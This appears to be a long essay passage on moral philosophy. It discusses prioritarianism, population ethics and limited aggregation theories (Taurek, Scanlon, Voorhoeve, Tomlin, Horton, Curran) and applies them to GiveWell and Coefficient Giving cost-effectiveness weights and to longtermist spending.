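With a γ of 5, more people would have to benefit than are now alive, so a prioritarian with weights that steep would never in practice let the person fall for such small gains. Larger gains weaken this protection. With a γ of 2, the number of people needed would drop from 37,576 to 451 if each better-off person gained 20 units rather than 0.2.

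Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, accepts this. He calls prioritarianism "an aggregative principle" and takes it to imply that a large enough sum of benefits at any higher level can outweigh any finite sum at a lower one. Atkinson's functions rule out such trade-offs in one odd case. When γ is 1 or more, g falls without limit as a person's level approaches zero, so no number of gains could make up for someone's falling all the way to zero. But with a γ of 1, gains to 4,152 people could outweigh a fall from 4 to 0.001. It is hard to believe that the last thousandth of a unit matters so much more than everything before it, so this looks like a defect of the functions rather than a reason to refuse such trade-offs.

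Prioritarian weights also depend on how well off people are, not on whether their gains are trivial. If everyone starts at 10, and one person would lose three units so that others could gain 0.2 each, square-root weighting raises the number of people who must gain from 16 to only 17. If the many are worse off than the one, priority weighting can lower the number needed. Suppose that someone at 100 would fall to 50 so that people at 4 could each gain 0.2. Justifying this takes 251 people under utilitarianism but only 60 under square-root weighting. The objection that a crowd's tiny gains can outweigh one person's serious loss is therefore different from the objection that utilitarianism gives the worst off no extra weight.

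### Refusing the trade

Leximin, which gives the worst off absolute priority, never allows a loss to the person at 4 to benefit people at 100, however many there are. It also forbids taking a hundredth of a unit from someone at 4 to raise a billion people from 4.1 to 100, which is the same fault seen in the example of Darsh's headaches.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise called prioritarianism with a lexical threshold. People below some level, such as having their basic needs met, get absolute priority over people above it, while ordinary priority weights apply among people on the same side. If the threshold is 10, gains to people at 100 can't outweigh one person's fall from 4 to 1, however many people gain. But gains of 0.2 to each of 31 people at 9 can outweigh it, if the weights follow the square root. The view still has a version of leximin's problem at the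 threshold, since a tiny loss to someone at 9.9 outweighs any gains to any number of people at 10.1.

Both views violate continuity, but a ranking can violate continuity and still aggregate. The encyclopedia describes one that adds up g and breaks exact ties by the sum of a second concave function. This ranking violates continuity because a tiny change in someone's well-being can break a tie in g and reverse the order of two outcomes, yet it lets benefits to many people outweigh a benefit to one, as ordinary prioritarianism does.

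### Populations of different sizes

When outcomes contain different numbers of people, adding up benefits has its most notorious consequence, Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion very happy people. The *Population Ethics* chapter of *Introduction to Utilitarianism* calls this the most prominent objection to the total view, which ranks populations by their total well-being. Total prioritarianism instead ranks them by the sum of g, with g set to zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living.

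The square root isn't defined for lives below zero, so the comparison below uses a function from the Kolm-Pollak family, g(w) = 1 − 2^(−w/25). This function doubles the weight on a small gain for every 25 units worse off a person is.

| | Total utilitarianism | Total prioritarianism |
|---|---|---|
| People at 1 needed to be better than ten billion at 100 | over 1 trillion | about 343 billion |
| People at −1 needed to be worse than ten billion at −100 | over 1 trillion | about 5.3 trillion |

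The 343 billion people at level 1 have 343 billion units of well-being in total, about a third of the trillion units that the ten billion happy people have. Priority weighting ranks the larger population as better despite its smaller total, which is the Super-repugnant Conclusion.

The heavier weight on low levels also favours creating people over helping them. Suppose that we can either raise an existing person from 50 to 60 or create a new person who will live at 10. The gain is ten units either way, but under the square root weighting the new life counts 4.7 times as much. Holtug points out that the new person gets no special weight for being merely possible, since the ten units count for more only because they start from zero. Even so, few people who want extra weight for the worst off intend this result.

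Prioritarians do better than utilitarians where lives are miserable (second row of the table). Total utilitarians and total prioritarians both accept the Negative Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are just barely not worth living is worse than ten billion people in extreme misery. But prioritarians need over five times as many mildly unhappy people to judge that population worse, because they give each unit of suffering more weight in the worst lives. Holtug adds that prioritarians should find the negative conclusion more disturbing than the positive one, since they think raising someone from −10 to −1 matters more than raising someone from 1 to 10.

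Total prioritarianism also makes creating a miserable person worse than creating an equally happy one is good. With the function above, one life at −25 cancels out two lives at 25. Holtug prefers this to the stronger claim, which some philosophers accept, that creating happy people adds no value. On that claim, he argues, humanity should stop having children if even one of them would have a life not worth living, because nobody else's happiness could make up for it. From this he concludes that prioritarianism is the more plausible view even about population size, reversing his 1999 position. His case depends partly on already caring more about misery than about happiness, so it should persuade wavering prioritarians more than utilitarians.

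### Ways of escape

Parfit's suggestion that the Priority View applies only when the same people exist in every outcome seems to remove the problem. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, argues that it doesn't. The argument resembles Huemer's but needs a weaker premise about adding people. Here it is with illustrative numbers for two people, Pia and Quinn:

1. It is better for Pia to be at 50 and Quinn at 49 than for Pia to be at 100 and Quinn at 1. Prioritarians must accept comparisons like this one, where a slightly smaller gain goes to the worse-off person.
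2. Pia alone at 100 is at least as good as Pia at 50 and Quinn at 49. Pia is better off, there is no inequality, and the total is larger.
3. So Pia alone at 100 is better than Pia at 100 and Quinn at 1.

The conclusion implies that adding Quinn makes the world worse, even though Quinn has a life worth living and Pia loses nothing. An egalitarian can explain this by the inequality that Quinn's existence creates. Francis argues that a prioritarian can't, because prioritarians care only about absolute levels, and Quinn's level is good. If they also apply separability to populations of different sizes, then an addition that makes one world worse must make every world worse. So a prioritarian who keeps the first premise must either deny the second, and accept that less well-being spread over more people can be better, or hold that adding good lives can be bad.

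Critical-level theories hold that adding good lives can be bad. If the critical level is 25, adding a life at 20 makes the world worse, even though that life is well worth living. On the utilitarian version, adding 11 such lives is worse than adding one person who suffers at −25. On the prioritarian version with the function above, it takes 21 such lives.

Utilitarians and prioritarians can both use this escape. Holtug lists several others open to both, including ranking populations by their average, counting only people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose, and letting the value of a life depend on how many others there are, but he finds none of them promising. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting some other highly plausible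 principle. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, show that many views thought to avoid it don't always do so. Averaging, for example, can favor adding many lives barely worth living over adding fewer excellent ones. If a million people already live at −50, adding a million at 1 raises the average to −24.5, while adding 10,000 at 100 raises it only to −48.5.

Holtug also rejects a mixed theory that applies priority to people who exist in both outcomes and plain addition to people who exist in only one. The weights then change with the comparison, and the rankings can be circular. Suppose a person's priority-weighted well-being is 20 times the square root of their level, which makes a unit at level 100 count the same as a plain unit. Three outcomes are possible: X, with Pia at 100 and Quinn at 1; Y, with both of them at 49; and Z, with Pia and a third person, Rosa, at 49.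 Y is better than X by 60, because Pia and Quinn exist in both outcomes and priority applies to both of them. Y and Z are equally good. But X is better than Z by 12, because Pia's higher level in X counts for 60 with priority, while the difference between Quinn and Rosa counts at its plain value of 48.

The problem of population size gives prioritarians no general reason to move toward or away from utilitarianism. Total prioritarianism has a worse version of the Repugnant Conclusion than total utilitarianism does, but a milder version of the negative Repugnant Conclusion. Each way of avoiding these conclusions has roughly the same drawbacks for prioritarians as for utilitarians.

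### What charity evaluators add up

Effective altruists rarely choose between populations of trillions, but many of them rely on calculations that add up benefits across people, trading small benefits to many against large benefits to a few. These calculations direct a lot of money. According to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and its partner Good Ventures had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028.

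GiveWell compares programmes using what it calls moral weights, which are numbers for the value of different results. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. On that scale, GiveWell (2025) gives these values:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a newborn's death | 84 |
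| Preventing a forty-year-old's death | 86 |
| Preventing a five-year-old's death | 134 |

GiveWell's value for a one-year-old is 127, so a malaria programme that prevents the deaths of 100 one-year-olds scores 12,700 units. A programme that doubles consumption for 13,000 people for a year scores 13,000. If the two programmes cost the same and had no other effects, the second would rank higher under GiveWell's values, and the 100 children the first would have saved would die. In practice GiveWell funds few programmes aimed mainly at raising incomes, but its own example shows how much the ranking depends on the value given to consumption relative to lives. Doubling the value of consumption would raise an income programme from six times the value of cash transfers to twelve. It would also raise a life-saving programme from ten times to twelve, because children who survive in better health earn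 more as adults.

The formula behind the unit also applies to much smaller benefits. In a spreadsheet, GiveWell assigns 1.44 units to a rise of one in the natural logarithm of a person's consumption for a year, which makes a doubling worth 1 unit. A one per cent rise is then worth about 0.014 units, so raising the consumption of about 9,400 people by one per cent for a year would count as much as saving the life of a five-year-old. So would giving an extra five cents over the year to each of about 930,000 people who live on 500 dollars a year.

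Coefficient Giving uses a similar formula. Its unit is the value of one dollar to someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year, and Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the value of a rise in income as

50,000 × ln((income gain + starting income) / starting income).

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* values a healthy year of life at around 100,000 units, roughly the same as a one per cent rise in income for 200 people. On this scale, a dollar for someone on 500 dollars a year is worth about 100 units. Coefficient Giving normally expects at least 2,000 units per dollar from a grant, so giving cash to such a person falls well below that minimum.

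### Whether these values include priority

The logarithm gives far more weight to a poor person's dollar than to a rich person's, but that alone doesn't make it prioritarian. Coefficient Giving values a dollar 100 times as much for someone on 500 dollars as for someone on 50,000 because, it says, the dollar does the poorer person 100 times as much good. Hickman's evidence is also about how much money benefits people. People's reports of their own well-being rise roughly in line with the logarithm of their income, and workers respond to wage changes much as they would if money benefited them in that way. The formula therefore reflects the diminishing value of money. Someone who also gave priority to the worse off would value a one per cent rise in income more for the poorer person, whereas Coefficient Giving values it equally for both.

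Coefficient Giving's treatment of health is harder to classify. If a year of life contains more well-being for a richer person, a strict utilitarian would value the richer person's healthy year more. Coefficient Giving's general figure for a healthy year doesn't vary with income, so it favours the poor more than that strict utilitarian would. But the figure may only be a convenient simplification, and people who think a healthy year is equally good for rich and poor can use it without giving anyone priority.

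GiveWell's value for saving a young child is much closer to a plain sum of benefits than to a priority-weighted one, although its values for deaths might seem to give priority to people who would otherwise die young. For a rough comparison, suppose that a healthy year is one unit of well-being, that a one-year-old who survives will have 60 units over a whole life, and that the people whose consumption doubles will also have 60. On GiveWell's figure for disability, doubling someone's consumption for a year is then worth 1/2.3, or 0.43 of a unit. Saving the child adds 59 units, which equals 136 doublings. If we take the square root of each person's lifetime well-being, it equals 241, because the child would otherwise have the worst life of anyone involved. GiveWell's value is 127. It is close to the plain sum partly because GiveWell worked out the 2.3 by dividing its values for deaths by the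 years of life that remained. But GiveWell left children under ten out of that calculation because it values younger children's deaths at less per remaining year, whereas a prioritarian who looks at whole lives would value them at more.

GiveWell didn't derive its values from any moral theory. It took the overall level of these values from a survey of poor people in Kenya and Ghana, together with its other research. To set the differences between ages, it gave 60 per cent of the weight to the answers of about 70 large donors, 30 per cent to remaining years of life and 10 per cent to the views of one staff member. GiveWell says its present approach is unsatisfactory and lacks "a clear rationale". A donor can't tell from these values whether GiveWell is utilitarian, because the people surveyed may have had many different reasons for their answers.

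### What someone who uses the sums has to accept

Many of the people these charities try to help reject any trade between children's lives and cash. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews in which the research organisation IDinsight asked people living in extreme poverty to choose between programmes that would save children's lives and programmes that would give cash transfers in their communities. About 38 per cent always chose to save more lives, even when the alternative was 10 million dollars in transfers. Another 8 per cent always chose the cash, and 54 per cent switched as the number of transfers rose. IDinsight repeated the question in Kenya in 2025 with methods meant to make the answers more realistic. Its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that roughly a quarter still said no number of cash recipients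 would persuade them.

Some of these people may not have wanted to look callous to an interviewer, and some told the researchers that life is sacred and can't be compared with cash. Whatever their reasons, their answers can't be averaged with the others, because someone who would never make the trade has no exchange rate. Any finite number that a researcher assigns to them treats their refusal as willingness to trade at a high price. The 2019 choices between programmes implied that a young child's life was worth 318 doublings of consumption. GiveWell warned that such results depend heavily on how researchers treat the people who refused.

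The same survey can also be used to justify an exchange rate without adding up benefits across people. IDinsight asked people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death for themselves or their own child. On average they would pay about 204 dollars to cut a young child's risk by 5 in 1,000, or roughly 41,000 dollars for each death averted, which equals 143 doublings. Each parent is weighing their own family's money against their own child's safety. If every family in a village would rather have the cash than a small reduction in risk, a donor can give them the cash because each family prefers it, even though a child will probably die as a result. This is the ex ante Pareto principle again, and it doesn't help when the cash would go to one district and the malaria medicine to another. The answers are also unreliable. Only about a third of respondents knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger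 than a risk of 2 in 1,000, and in an earlier pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective.

A donor who uses GiveWell's values to choose between districts therefore accepts some aggregation, because in that choice enough doublings of consumption can outweigh a child's life. The donor needn't accept aggregation in every choice. Coefficient Giving calls its own calculations "only tools to aid in decision-making", and a donor can use such calculations to divide a budget without thinking that a large enough total would justify killing or lying. The donor can also reject the formula for very small gains. Doubling what a very poor person can spend for a year is a substantial benefit, and someone can believe that 135 such benefits outweigh a child's life while denying that any number of five-cent gains would. But the logarithm has no point at which a gain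 becomes too small to count, so the donor has to choose one and explain why benefits just above it add up when benefits just below it don't.

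## Whether one can count numbers without adding up small benefits

Suppose a donor would rather save ten children than one, but thinks that no number of five-cent gains could outweigh a child's life. This donor needs a way to let numbers count without adding up every benefit. Philosophers have looked for one since the 1970s, mostly by considering rescues in which someone can help one group or another but not both.

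### Five lives or one

The debate began when Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that numbers count at all. He imagines having a small supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would give it to the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for, since none of the five would lose more than David. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and Taurek thinks it would be absurd for the five to ask him to consider their combined happiness. He also argues that pain doesn't add up across people, since a crowd's minor headaches never amount to anyone's migraine. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same for fifty people against one.

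Part of this argument moves from what people may do for themselves to what a stranger may do for them. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines this step using a case in which one stranger will lose his life and another will lose an arm. Taurek thinks that the second man may save his own arm instead of the first man's life, and that anyone else in a position to help may therefore do the same. This doesn't follow if people may give extra weight to their own lives and limbs, since a bystander has no such reason to prefer the arm. Parfit also thinks that numbers matter because each person counts equally, so we can count them without imagining one enormous loss.

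T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without weighing groups against each other. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and that only individuals can object. Suppose we can save either Ann or both Ben and Cal from death. If only Ann and Ben were in danger, their claims would be evenly balanced. If we toss a coin between Ann and the pair, Cal can complain that we are acting as we would if he weren't there. To give his life the same weight as the others', we have to let it break the tie. With larger groups, we can pair off people from each side, one against one, and save the side with people left over.

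Frances Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1993) contains a similar idea. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart quotes Kamm's principle that equal and opposing claims balance each other, so only the "unbalanced" ones can decide the case. Kamm also argued from outcomes that it is worse if Ben and Cal die than if Ann does, because it is worse if both men die than if only Ben does, and Ben's death is just as bad as Ann's.

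Otsuka objected to Scanlon in 2000 that Cal's claim wins only because Ben's is on the same side, so Ben's and Cal's claims together defeat Ann's. A follower of Taurek can also deny that Ann's and Ben's claims were exactly balanced. An extra ten dollars on the lawyer's salary doesn't usually decide the matter for someone torn between careers in law and music, so being unable to choose is different from finding a tie. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that people who ignore numbers make inconsistent choices. The comparison with careers shows at least that Taurek's position is hard to hold when the numbers are very unequal, because an extra ten million dollars probably would settle the choice of career, while Taurek wouldn't let any number of extra lives settle whom to save.

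The tie-breaking argument needs a limit. Suppose we can either save Ann's life, or save Ben's life and cure Cal's sore throat. If an unbalanced claim always breaks the tie, we must save Ben because of Cal's throat, and Ann loses an even chance of living. Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities avoids this by excluding gains and losses that are too small to matter when others have much more at stake. The argument also gives no answer when every claim on one side is weaker than the claim on the other.

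### Claims that are close enough

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. We can't free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching a World Cup match, which has an hour left, and Jones's injuries won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. But he doesn't think we should always help whoever has most at stake. In his view, a lesser harm may be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, and then the numbers on each side matter.

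Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a theory called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in five steps, which in slightly different words are these:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if we can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off its holder would be without it.
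4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The third step gives priority to the worse off, and the fifth is ordinary addition. The theory differs from prioritarianism in the fourth step, which removes some claims before the rest are added. For example, suppose that claims have the strengths in this table and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. The strengths and the one-tenth threshold are only illustrations.

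| What will happen without help | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 |
| Paralysis | 200 |
| Loss of a finger | 20 |
| A headache | 0.01 |

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1,000, from paralysis 200, and from a headache 0.01, and that a claim is relevant to death only if it is at least a tenth as strong. If we can save either one person from death or six from paralysis, we should save the six, because their claims are relevant and add up to 1,200. If only four people faced paralysis, we should save the one, because the four claims add up to only 800. Adding a billion people with headaches to the four makes no difference, because their claims are too weak to be relevant. Someone who added up every claim would get 10,000,800 on that side and let the one person die.

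Voorhoeve also offers a reason for drawing such a line. People are permitted to care more about their own lives than about strangers', but only up to a point. A man needn't give up his legs to save a stranger's life, but he must put up with a headache to do so. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, calls this criterion the Sacrifice Test. On this test, a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one only if its holder could permissibly refuse to give up what he has at stake to spare the other person. Someone who would be wrong to keep his headache pill while a stranger died for lack of it therefore can't ask a third party to weigh his headache against the stranger's life, and the same is true of each of a billion people with headaches.

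Taurek had come close to the same idea. He admitted that he would sometimes spare one person a great loss rather than spare another a small one, and he thought that in just those situations the second person should prefer this too.

Limited aggregation can conflict with utilitarianism over which outcomes are better or over whom we ought to help. Temkin applies it to outcomes. He thinks it is worse for fifty people to be quadriplegic than for virtually any number to have a short, mild headache, so he denies that enough small harms must add up to something worse than a few great ones. Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve apply it to whom we ought to help. Someone who agrees with them can accept that a world with a billion fewer headaches and one more death is better, and still think we ought to save the life. That person accepts the utilitarian ranking of outcomes but rejects consequentialism, even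 if they believe in no constraint against lying or killing.

### Circles and third options

Suppose we can save only one of three groups. Without our help, one person will die, ten people will be paralysed, and 150 people will each lose a finger. The ten beat the one by 2,000 to 1,000. The 150 beat the ten by 3,000 to 2,000, since a strength of 20 is just relevant to 200. But the one beats the 150, because the loss of a finger isn't relevant to death, so the verdicts form a circle. Longer circles can include headaches. If each step moves to claims a tenth as strong, held by slightly more than ten times as many people, five steps lead from one death to somewhat more than 100,000 headaches, although no number of headaches could outweigh the death directly.

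When all three groups need help, the claim against death is the strongest, so the finger injuries don't count and we should save the ten. Without the dying person, we should save the 150. So the presence of someone we won't save changes which of the other two groups we should help. That looks irrational, like ordering beef instead of fish on learning that the restaurant also serves lamb.

Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the dying person changes the moral character of the choice. It would be disrespectful to let someone die to save other people's fingers, but not to prevent paralysis. Tomlin finds this convincing, and points out that utilitarians can also have circular preferences when they choose between people. If a candidate would be miserable about losing to one particular rival, a utilitarian may have to prefer the first of three candidates to the second, the second to the third and the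 third to the first. This defence is harder to use for Temkin's version, which implies that one outcome can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

Tomlin's own objections come from groups whose members have different things at stake. When one dying person is again set against six people facing paralysis, the six win by 1,200 to 1,000. Now eleven people who will each lose a finger join the dying person, and a billion people who will each lose a finger join the six. If we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, the eleven count because their claims are compared with paralysis, while the billion don't count because theirs are compared with death. The dying person's group now wins by 1,220 to 1,200. The six people's group gained about 90 million times as many people with the same injury as the other group did, yet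 these additions turned its win into a loss. Tomlin thinks this violates the principle that equal claims deserve equal consideration.

We could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew. With the figures used here, the crew might choose between saving 100 people from losing a finger and saving six from paralysis. The claims of the 100 total 2,000 and those of the six total 1,200, so the crew should go to the 100. On the way, they hear that this group also includes a dying person. Lost fingers are irrelevant when compared with a death, so the group's claims fall to 1,000, and the crew should turn around and save the six. Adding the person in greatest need has made the group less worth saving. Tomlin tries two more complicated rules, finds that they also lead to reversals, and suspects that no rule can avoid every problem of this sort.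 He had been ready to accept limited aggregation based on relevance until he thought of these cases.

Kirsten Mann has defended the theory against Tomlin in *The relevance view* and in a doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026). Part of the answer may depend on what respect for the dying requires, which Curran notes Mann has also discussed. People may think that we must ignore weak claims altogether when someone's life is at stake, or only that weak claims mustn't be part of our reason for letting that person die. The lifeboat crew can accept the weaker requirement, since the 100 fingers give them a reason to go where the dying person is.

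Another way out, which Tomlin credits partly to Victor Tadros, is to settle claims one at a time. We begin with the strongest claim and ask whether enough relevant claims on the other side match it. In the lifeboat case, five of the people facing paralysis match the dying person. That leaves one person facing paralysis against 100 who will lose a finger, and the crew carry on. In the case with a billion fingers, the same method favours the six and the billion. Tomlin's main worry is that a headache could decide whether someone lives, because five cases of paralysis exactly match one death in the table and a single headache on either side would break the tie.

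### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) argues that views of this kind must accept one of two bad results. Hart restates the argument with hospital wards, and it also works with the strengths used here. A hospital can treat only one of two wards. Ward 1 has one dying patient, and ward 2 has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger, so on these views the hospital should treat ward 1. Then 50 patients facing paralysis arrive on ward 1 and six on ward 2. If the hospital matches the dying patient with those six, they outweigh the death. That leaves 50 cases of paralysis, worth 10,000, against 1,000 fingers, worth 20,000. The hospital should now switch to ward 2, although ward 1 has received over eight times as many new patients with the same condition.

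To avoid this, the hospital has to stay with ward 1. But if it had faced two separate choices, it would have treated the six patients facing paralysis rather than the dying patient, and saved the 1,000 fingers rather than the 50 patients facing paralysis. So each group on ward 1 would lose its own comparison, yet the two win when the hospital compares whole wards. Horton illustrates how strange this is with two pairs of buttons, in which each button saves one group. A person whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once would press one winning group's button and then the other's. Someone with slightly longer arms could permissibly press both losing groups' buttons together. Horton concludes that we should always aggregate.

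Hart agrees that switching to ward 2 would be indefensible, but argues that limited aggregation can avoid this result and not the other. The same four groups can be paired so that both groups on ward 1 win, since the dying patient defeats the 1,000 fingers and 50 cases of paralysis defeat six. Hart thinks this isn't so bad. A football team can lose even if each of its players is better than his counterpart, because players affect one another's game. Claims also affect one another, since a dying patient can make fingers irrelevant.

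Hart's rule is to match each claim with the closest relevant one. The six patients facing paralysis on ward 2 are matched with six of the 50 on ward 1. That leaves nobody to match the dying patient, so the rule favours ward 1. The hospital can then tell someone who will be paralysed that it is saving others from paralysis, which is easier to accept than hearing that it is saving fingers. Hart thinks we should make the two button choices separately, regardless of how long our arms are, because they are independent of each other.

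Hart's answer resolves the case of the arms, but it still depends heavily on whether choices are linked. A hospital that can choose group by group saves 1,006 people and lets one die and 50 become paralysed. If it had to accept or reject that result as a whole, it would reject it. Horton has since argued that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when people face risks and make several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same difficulty arises without risk. He attributes it to principles about how decisions at different times must fit together, and he rejects those principles.

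Liao and Lim (2024) suggest a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what else is at stake. Suppose the threshold falls between paralysis and the loss of a finger, and claims above it always come before claims below it. Then 150 lost fingers no longer outweigh ten cases of paralysis, and the circle disappears. But no number of people with injuries just below the threshold can then outweigh one person whose injury is just above it. Prioritarians with a lexical threshold face the same difficulty.

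### A tyranny of the many or of the few

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, identify a more general obstacle to ranking outcomes consistently. They prove that if tiny gains to well-off people, however many, can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, and we accept replication invariance, then we must give the worst off absolute priority. Replication invariance means that if one outcome is better than another, it is still better when we copy both populations the same number of times.

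An example that uses the Pigou-Dalton principle shows how this happens. Suppose that raising one person from a level of 1 to 4 is worth a loss of 0.2 units to each person at 100, however many people are at 100. Suppose also that the population has 1,000 people at 1 and a huge number at 100.

1. We raise one of the 1,000 to 4 and take 0.2 from everyone at 100. By assumption, this is an improvement.
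2. We share the three units among the 1,000, so that each is at 1.003. By the Pigou-Dalton principle, this is a further improvement.
3. So it is better to give each of the 1,000 people 0.003 units, even though everyone at 100 loses 0.2.
4. The population consists of 1,000 copies of a smaller one, which has a single person at 1. By replication invariance, a gain of 0.003 to that one person justifies taking 0.2 from everyone else, however many there are.

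With more people at the bottom, each person's gain can be as small as we like, and repeating the steps makes the losses larger. If there are 100,000 people at the bottom, a hundred rounds give each of them 0.003 units in total and take 20 units from everyone at the top, provided the original judgement still holds as the levels change. Someone who refused to let tiny gains to many people outweigh one person's large loss must then accept that one person's tiny gain can outweigh large losses to many.

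Utilitarians and ordinary prioritarians accept the tyranny of the many, and supporters of leximin accept the tyranny of the few. A follower of Voorhoeve can reject the third line, which assumes that two improvements in a row make an improvement overall. His theory is about whom to help in a particular choice, so it doesn't have to combine verdicts from separate choices. If we had to choose directly between 0.003 units for each person at the bottom and 0.2 for each person at 100, the losses of 0.2 would be relevant under moderate priority weights, and we should prevent them if enough people faced them. This way out of the theorem relies on the same feature that produced the circle, so anyone who finds circles intolerable has to accept one of the two tyrannies.

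### What a donor would fund

Much of effective altruists' advice would still hold under limited aggregation. Equal claims are always relevant to one another, so if two malaria programmes cost the same and one saves 100 children while the other saves 80, a donor who believes in limited aggregation funds the first. Only someone like Taurek, who denies that the numbers should count, would toss a coin. Serious disabilities can also be added up and weighed against deaths, so the donor can accept that curing enough people of blindness matters more than saving one life.

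The Sacrifice Test provides the cut-off that GiveWell's logarithm lacks. Five dollars is one per cent of the yearly income of someone who lives on 500. If that person could save a stranger's child by giving up five dollars, it would be wrong to refuse, so claims to such gains are irrelevant to a child's death and no number of them can outweigh it. Giving up 500 dollars, which would double that person's income, is much harder. The money may pay for enough food or for school, and many people would say that he could keep it. If they are right, doublings of income are relevant to a child's life, and a donor can weigh the two much as GiveWell does. If they are wrong, no number of cash transfers can outweigh saving a child. Donors who accept the same theory could therefore support different charities. The Kenyans who told IDinsight that no number of cash recipients would outweigh the children may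 have judged that cash wasn't relevant.

Dividing a budget raises a further problem. Tomlin imagines a hospital trust with a million dollars. Two dying patients need operations that cost 500,000 dollars each, and a billion people need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. Voorhoeve's theory doesn't apply here, because the trust could help any two of these people, so on his definition no two claims compete. Yet the dying obviously seem to compete with the people who have headaches. One remedy is to ignore every claim that is irrelevant to the strongest claim anyone has on the budget, but this can waste money. Suppose the trust can save a dying patient very cheaply and has to spend the rest either on a few people with severe impairments that are very expensive to treat, or on a multitude with mild impairments that are cheap to treat. Under the rule, it must ignore the multitude because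 their claims are irrelevant to that of a patient it has already saved. The rule would be even stricter for international donors, because someone is always dying of something the donors could pay to prevent.

Tomlin's other remedy is to settle the strongest claim, then use what is left for the next strongest, and so on. He shows that this leaves it unclear how much the donor owes someone whose claim has already lost. The question is also practical, because the Netherlands has considered a system for setting health priorities that Voorhoeve regards as an example of his theory.

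### Tiny chances for vast numbers

Limited aggregation most threatens advice about small chances of enormous benefits. Curran describes a philanthropist who can pay either for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients or for research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. This would save 50 lives on average, so anyone who adds up expected benefits will fund the research. But the research would lower each inhabitant's chance of dying by only one in two million. Curran applies the Sacrifice Test to a man who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. He ought to cross, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Claims to avoid tiny risks therefore aren't relevant to claims to avoid nearly certain death, and 100 million of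 them can't outweigh even one patient's claim.

Supporters of the research can reply that what matters is who will actually die, whoever they turn out to be. This reply works if each inhabitant faces a separate risk, because about 50 more of them would then die without the research, and Arthur could tell the ten patients that he let them die to save 50 others. But a catastrophe kills everyone or nobody. Arthur is almost certain that funding the research will save no one, so he can't tell the patients that. Curran concludes that, on either approach, limited aggregation requires Arthur to treat the patients.

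The two approaches differ on malaria nets and vaccines. Suppose that, for the same money, a donor can either save one child who would certainly die or lower the risk of death for each of 2,000 children by 5 in 1,000. Because the 2,000 children face largely separate risks, about ten more of them will live. If we judge by who will actually die, the ten outweigh the one. If we judge by each child's prospects, a risk reduction of half a per cent is worth far less than a tenth of a life, which is too little to count against saving the one child, however many children the nets would protect. People who believe in limited aggregation and give to malaria charities must therefore either judge by outcomes and accept the resulting violations of ex ante Pareto, or rely on the fact that donors seldom find a certain rescue at the same price.

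Judging by outcomes works only if we discount for improbability before deciding what is relevant. Curran imagines a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but create a tiny risk that a falling plane would kill the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we decided what is relevant before considering how unlikely the death was, no amount of saved time could justify the flight path, which is hard to believe.

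Curran's argument excludes much of what longtermists recommend, even if future people have the same moral status as people alive now. It still allows some long-term projects, such as leaving money in trust, which might be very likely to benefit future people. Curran recognises that readers may instead conclude that a theory is too restrictive if it forbids spending on catastrophes and natural disasters. Many people will find it harder to give up protection against disasters than to let enough small claims outweigh a large one, and Curran suspects that no theory can satisfy both intuitions.

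### Whether anyone in the movement agrees

None of the leading effective altruists discussed above says he believes in limited aggregation. MacAskill's remark that saving more lives remains better as the numbers grow is consistent with that view, because he is comparing lives with lives. His support for longtermism, however, isn't easy to reconcile with Curran's argument. Researchers close to the movement know the argument, because Curran presented it at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

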